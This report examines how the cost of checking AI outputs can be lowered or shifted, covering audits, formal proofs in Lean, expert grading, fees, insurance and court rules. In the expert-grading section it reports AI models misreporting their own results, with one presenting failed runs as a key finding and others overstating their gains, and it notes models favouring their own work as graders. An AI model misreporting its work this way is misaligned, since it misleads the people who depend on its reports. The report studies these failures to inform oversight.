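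In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" imply more settled science than exists. She points out that there are no established methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to do well on them. An auditor could still establish whether a developer had followed its own safety policy, but whether that policy was good enough would remain a matter of judgement. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence so that more people can judge it.

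Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. If a full audit took ten times as much work as METR's assessment and cost $2.15 million a year, a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend almost 11%. Exempting small developers makes more sense here than for hiring software, because training a frontier model usually costs a lot. But a revenue threshold would also exempt a small company that modifies a powerful model someone else has released.

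The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR has worked with the large developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If it placed six people in each of the five, as it has at Anthropic, it would need 30, more than the total technical staff listed on its website. Consulting companies such as Accenture could supply more people, but few of those people will have trained or tested a frontier model. Most people with that experience work for the developers, which can also hire away an assessor's best staff.

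A law requiring audits could attract more people to auditing by guaranteeing demand. If it came too soon, developers might meet it by hiring auditors who lack the skill or access to find anything important. The EU code makes an exception for developers who search for qualified outside evaluators and fail to find any. This avoids forcing developers to hire unqualified evaluators, but it also lets a model go without an outside evaluation when qualified evaluators are scarcest.

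## Ways to lower the cost of checking or move it to someone else

A shortage of qualified checkers matters less if each check takes less of their time. Checking time has fallen most so far in mathematics, where a computer can now confirm a proof that would take a person years to read.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The author, who may be a person or an AI, uses it to write out the definitions, the theorem and the proof. A small program called the kernel then compares every step with a fixed set of logical rules. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to 2*k* for some whole number *k*:

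1. Since *a* and *b* are even, *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*.
2. Therefore *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
3. Since *k* + *m* is a whole number, *a* + *b* is even.

For step 2, the author must supply a proven rule that allows the 2 to move outside the brackets, and the kernel confirms that the rule applies. If the author leaves a gap or misuses a rule, the kernel rejects the proof, so a mathematician doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

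In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof as about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second would take almost 12,000 hours, or nearly six working years.

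The work exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typing errors, but Axiom had to resolve 34 more serious departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) uses an alternative argument.

Skilled people still had to do some of the work. If all 31 credited contributors had worked on each of the project's 24 days, they would have spent 744 person-days on it, in addition to the cost of computing. But this work only had to be done once, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the kernel on the published code without hiring a group theorist.

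### What people must still check in a formal proof

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but only someone who knows the subject can confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives an earlier version of the classification of finite simple groups in a few lines of Lean, but those lines rely on definitions of every family of groups in the classification, and a reader has to check those definitions too.

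Some mistakes in a definition would show up when the agents tried to prove the theorem. If a typo removed a group from the list, for example, the theorem would be false and the agents could not prove it. An error that made the list too long would be more dangerous, because the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. Experts should therefore look hardest for mistakes that make a statement easier to prove.

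Anyone checking a proof also needs to know what it assumes. Van Doorn added an axiom that lets the author treat any statement as proved, because the aim at that stage was to state theorems without proving them. The same axiom hidden in a finished proof would make the proof worthless. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so this check takes seconds.

The people who judge the formal statement may not be independent. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of its AI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, which describes forces between subatomic particles, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. OpenAI's choice of physicists matters little for the logic, which a computer can check, but it matters for judging whether the formal statement describes the right physics.

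Few of the outputs described so far could be checked with Lean. A formal proof could show that DNA software correctly implements its published method, something nobody outside Cybergenetics had examined for TrueAllele. But it could not show that the method is suitable for a faint sample containing DNA from three people. That has to be tested on samples with known contributors, just as a sepsis alert has to be tested on patients.

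### Work that experts grade by hand

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

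One mistake shows why this kind of grading takes an expert. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader without experience of such experiments could easily have believed it.

Epoch dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has now partly automated that task. A supervisor can see at a glance whether a simple chart is right, so checking doesn't use up the labour saved.

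*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer who relied on the benchmarks alone would have missed this 17-point gap. Epoch could not have left the grading to the models, because they preferred their own output to better human work.

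A model's own account of its results can't replace expert checking either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

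### When AI can check AI

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the checker may miss the same errors that the first system makes. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and each AI check catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognise. In the last column, half of the errors lie in a blind spot that all the systems share:

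| Number of AI checks | Errors left with no shared blind spot | Errors left with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | 260 |
| 3 | 4 | 252 |

A user who assumed that the checks were independent would expect four errors to remain after three checks, but the actual number was 252. More checks of the same kind could not reduce it below 250.

The evidence for shared weaknesses is fairly good. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of models from the same family, even after researchers accounted for real differences in quality. The models may be favouring a familiar style, but a checker that rewards style is still a poor judge of truth. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an AI reviewer of AI-written papers "cannot be trusted in isolation".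 Reviewers who could also examine the material behind the papers, such as code, found three kinds of failure.

AI review does catch real errors, though. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. Twenty of the first laboratory's 62 agents made 32 public corrections to their claims before publishing their studies. About two-thirds of all the agents ran on Claude models, so many probably had similar blind spots. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them, and nearly every experiment was small enough for another agent to rerun the code.

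Maier therefore calls the agents reliable checkers when they run the code. This weakens Catalini and colleagues' warning but doesn't refute it. Two models may share a false belief about what a program does, but running the program gives them an answer that doesn't depend on that belief. The number of corrections doesn't show how many errors the agents missed.

For legal work, an AI checker is most useful for looking up a citation or finding the passage that supports a claim. It is much less trustworthy at judging whether a concession helps the client. Using a checker from another developer should help somewhat, but only by having an expert grade a sample can a firm learn how many errors both systems miss.

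### Making authors pay

AI has also weakened a free filter that science relied on. Plausible papers used to take months to write, so few people wrote bad ones in bulk. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that AI has removed much of the effort of writing papers without a similar reduction in the effort of checking them. The preprint server arXiv responded to the change in October 2025 by requiring survey articles in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first.

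STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to shift some of the burden of checking back to authors. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it.

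The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, but the public list for 2027 had 1,665. Assuming three reviewers spend five hours each on every paper, reviewing would take about 25,000 hours, up from about 12,000 for 800 submissions. If authors spent three hours making a video for each paper, the videos would take about 5,000 hours in total, a fifth of the reviewers' time.

These numbers don't prove that the rules failed, because there might have been even more submissions without the rules. Some of the growth may come from good work that AI made possible. But a limit of five only affects people who would have exceeded it, and an author can prepare for a short video with the same AI that helped write the paper. The videos could still save time if they let reviewers reject weak papers quickly.

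A refundable deposit would charge careless senders more than careful ones. Suppose a project like curl took $100 with each security report and returned it if the report was genuine. A sender who was right 5% of the time would lose an average of $95 per report, while one who was right 80% of the time would lose $20. The deposit would discourage an honest student who had found a real flaw but couldn't spare $100, so the project would need a free route for people it already trusts.

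Ma proposes that authors do more of the preparation for a check by publishing a "blueprint" alongside the paper. The blueprint would link each claim to the evidence, assumptions and definitions behind it. A reviewer who doubted one claim could go straight to its support without first reconstructing the argument from prose. The author would map the argument once, so that each reader doesn't have to.

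If a blueprint takes the author *A* hours and saves each checker *r* hours, it saves time overall when there are more than *A* / *r* checkers. An author who spends ten hours to save each checker one hour would need more than ten checkers, which is more than most papers get. Even if the blueprint doesn't save time overall, the ten hours it takes might discourage people from submitting papers in bulk.

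An AI could produce a plausible but false blueprint, and Ma acknowledges that a good blueprint requires expert judgement. But a false link between a claim and its evidence is easier to find when the author has stated it explicitly. The trial in which AI highlighting cut law students' reading time by 30% suggests that pointing readers to the evidence can save a lot of time. Ma limits the proposal to checking whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, and leaves reviewers to judge whether those claims are new or important.

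### Fees that fund the regulator

Where a check can't be made cheap, the law can make somebody else pay for it. Companies that want to sell drugs or medical devices in the United States pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and these now provide almost half of its budget. In the 2026 fiscal year, an application for a new drug with clinical data cost $4,682,003. Device companies paid less, with a discount for small ones:

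| Type of device application | Standard fee | Small business fee |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to a device already on sale (510(k)) | $26,067 | $6,517 |
| New type with low or moderate risk (De Novo) | $173,782 | $43,446 |
| High risk (premarket approval) | $579,272 | $144,818 |

A company pays the FDA a fee to review its product whether or not the FDA approves it, and the company can't choose its reviewer. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, which gave the FDA money for more staff, and drug reviews then became considerably faster. Small businesses get a discount, which larger companies in effect help to pay for. The EU also expects notified bodies to charge small AI developers less, but it doesn't compensate those bodies for the difference.

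Industry fees came with review deadlines, which the FDA negotiates with companies every five years. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be taken off the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, but the finding is a good reason not to judge a fee-funded regulator by its speed alone.

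A modest fee on hiring software could pay for much more enforcement. If New York City charged the standard 510(k) fee every year for each of 250 commercial tools, it would collect about $6.5 million. That would pay for 65 investigators at $100,000 each, more than the 48 needed to spend ten hours on each of 10,000 employers. Small developers would need a discount, which would reduce the total.

### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

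A fee can also go to a central body that appoints a private auditor, as in the Gujarat trial. Similarly, councils in England pay Public Sector Audit Appointments, a non-profit company that chooses an audit firm for each council and sets the fee. About 99% of eligible bodies joined the scheme for the five years from 2023. Because the company makes the appointments, a council in the scheme can't choose a lenient auditor, and a firm doesn't lose a client by reporting problems.

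But the scheme could not supply enough auditors. By the deadline of 30 September 2023, firms had delivered only five of 467 opinions on that year's accounts, and 918 opinions were outstanding in total. Tony Redmond had concluded in a 2020 official review that fees were at least 25% too low. The government eventually set cut-off dates by which auditors had to close old audits, even if they hadn't done enough work to give an opinion. A pool for AI audits would have the same problem if it paid too little, or if it started before enough people could do the work.

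### Public laboratories

Taxpayers can pay for the check directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition algorithms without charging the developers and publishes the results. For a 2019 report, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The report is available to police forces and defence lawyers, who could not have afforded such a test themselves.

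Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat this kind of checking as a public good, because each user benefits from it without reducing its value to others. NIST's tests, however, cover only the algorithms that developers choose to submit, which may not be the versions they sell. They also don't cover how a police officer picks and edits a photograph. A single published test suits questions about a whole system, but a public laboratory that checked individual outputs for free would probably develop a backlog, as Colorado's did for DNA.

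### Liability and insurance

Lawmakers could instead make developers pay for the harm their systems cause and let them decide how much checking to buy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer can be liable for injury or property damage from a defective system even if it wasn't negligent. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool could have a claim, but the directive doesn't cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased system would have to bring a claim under another law.

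Liability has little effect on a developer that can't pay. A company with assets of $1 million that causes $10 million of harm bears at most 10% of the loss, even if it is liable for all of it. Compulsory insurance would cover the rest, and an insurer that charged less for well-tested systems would give the developer a reason to test. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to insure AI outcomes, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service", to become valuable in its own right.

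Anaesthesia shows how this can work. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists accounted for a disproportionate share of malpractice payments by the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals. The insurer's records helped reveal a problem that a single hospital could easily have missed, and in 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients during surgery. Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, counted ten severe accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the change and one among 244,000 afterwards. These numbers are so small that a result at least this good would occur by chance about one time in five, even if the standards had no effect.

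Insurers have no comparable record of claims for most AI systems, and in late 2025 some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies. If developers can't get cover, a rule requiring it would effectively ban their systems. Insurance with a flat premium would compensate victims but give developers no reason to check. Moving all liability to the developer could also make doctors and other experts less careful, as De Chiara and colleagues found in their model.

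### Excluding evidence that nobody has tested

Courts can refuse to admit a result until the side offering it proves the method reliable, as the proposed Rule 707 would require for some AI evidence. New Jersey has long applied a similar condition to breath-testing machines. In *State v. Chun* (2008), software firms working for the manufacturer and the defendants reviewed the source code of the Alcotest machine. The state's supreme court accepted the machine on conditions that included a software correction and regular calibration. That review served every drink-driving case in the state, while the order that Corey Pickett's lawyers proposed would have allowed a review only for his defence.

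The state pays to meet these conditions, and it can lose evidence if it fails to meet them. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the court excluded results from machines that police had calibrated without a thermometer traceable to national standards. The decision put 20,667 people's tests in doubt. Some of those people had been convicted years earlier, because the rule could not help anyone until the omission was discovered.

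This kind of rule also doesn't affect outputs that never reach a courtroom, such as a face recognition match that police treat as a lead. Because most American criminal cases end in a plea, prosecutors seldom have to prove that their software is reliable.

### Exempting small organisations

Governments often respond to high fixed costs by exempting small organisations. An exemption also moves the cost to the people affected by errors that a check would have caught. In the invented example at the start of this report, a small user with 200 outputs a year would pay $54,000 to check them all, which would prevent $80,000 in losses. Exempting that user would save the $54,000 but leave the $80,000 in losses, half of which falls on other people.

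A subsidy would be better in this case. The user's own half of the averted loss is $40,000, so a payment of slightly more than $14,000 would make checking worthwhile for the user and protect other people from $40,000 of losses. Somebody would have to confirm that the user did the checking, and a subsidy makes sense only where the averted loss exceeds the full cost of the check. Simplified paperwork, which the EU now offers small firms, is safer than an exemption as long as the firms still have to test their systems.

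### Objections from innovation and regulatory capture

Fees, insurance and compulsory tests all make it more expensive to introduce an AI system, and some useful systems would never reach the market. A hospital that waits a year for approval of a good sepsis alert may also lose patients the alert would have saved. The cost *c* in the decision rule should include these lost benefits, which is a strong argument against charging device-sized fees for software that summarises meetings.

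The objection is weaker where buyers can't judge quality themselves, because a credible check can help a careful developer win customers. Drug companies accepted the FDA's fees in 1992 largely because they wanted faster reviews. An AI developer waiting for one of the EU's few notified bodies might likewise accept a higher fee for a faster review.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to bend the rules in its favour. Funding a regulator through company fees may make this easier, especially if companies negotiate the terms. But taxpayer funding leaves a regulator dependent on politicians, whom companies can also lobby. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, but the SEC was still able to cut its budget. A secure source of money is therefore not enough if someone else controls how much the regulator may spend.

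Lawmakers can reduce the risk that a regulator becomes too lenient by fixing the fee in law, charging it whatever the result, and giving the developer no say in who does the check. They can also pay a separate team to repeat a random sample of checks and publish the differences, which would make leniency harder to hide. If repeating a check costs as much as the original, a 5% sample adds about 5% to the bill.
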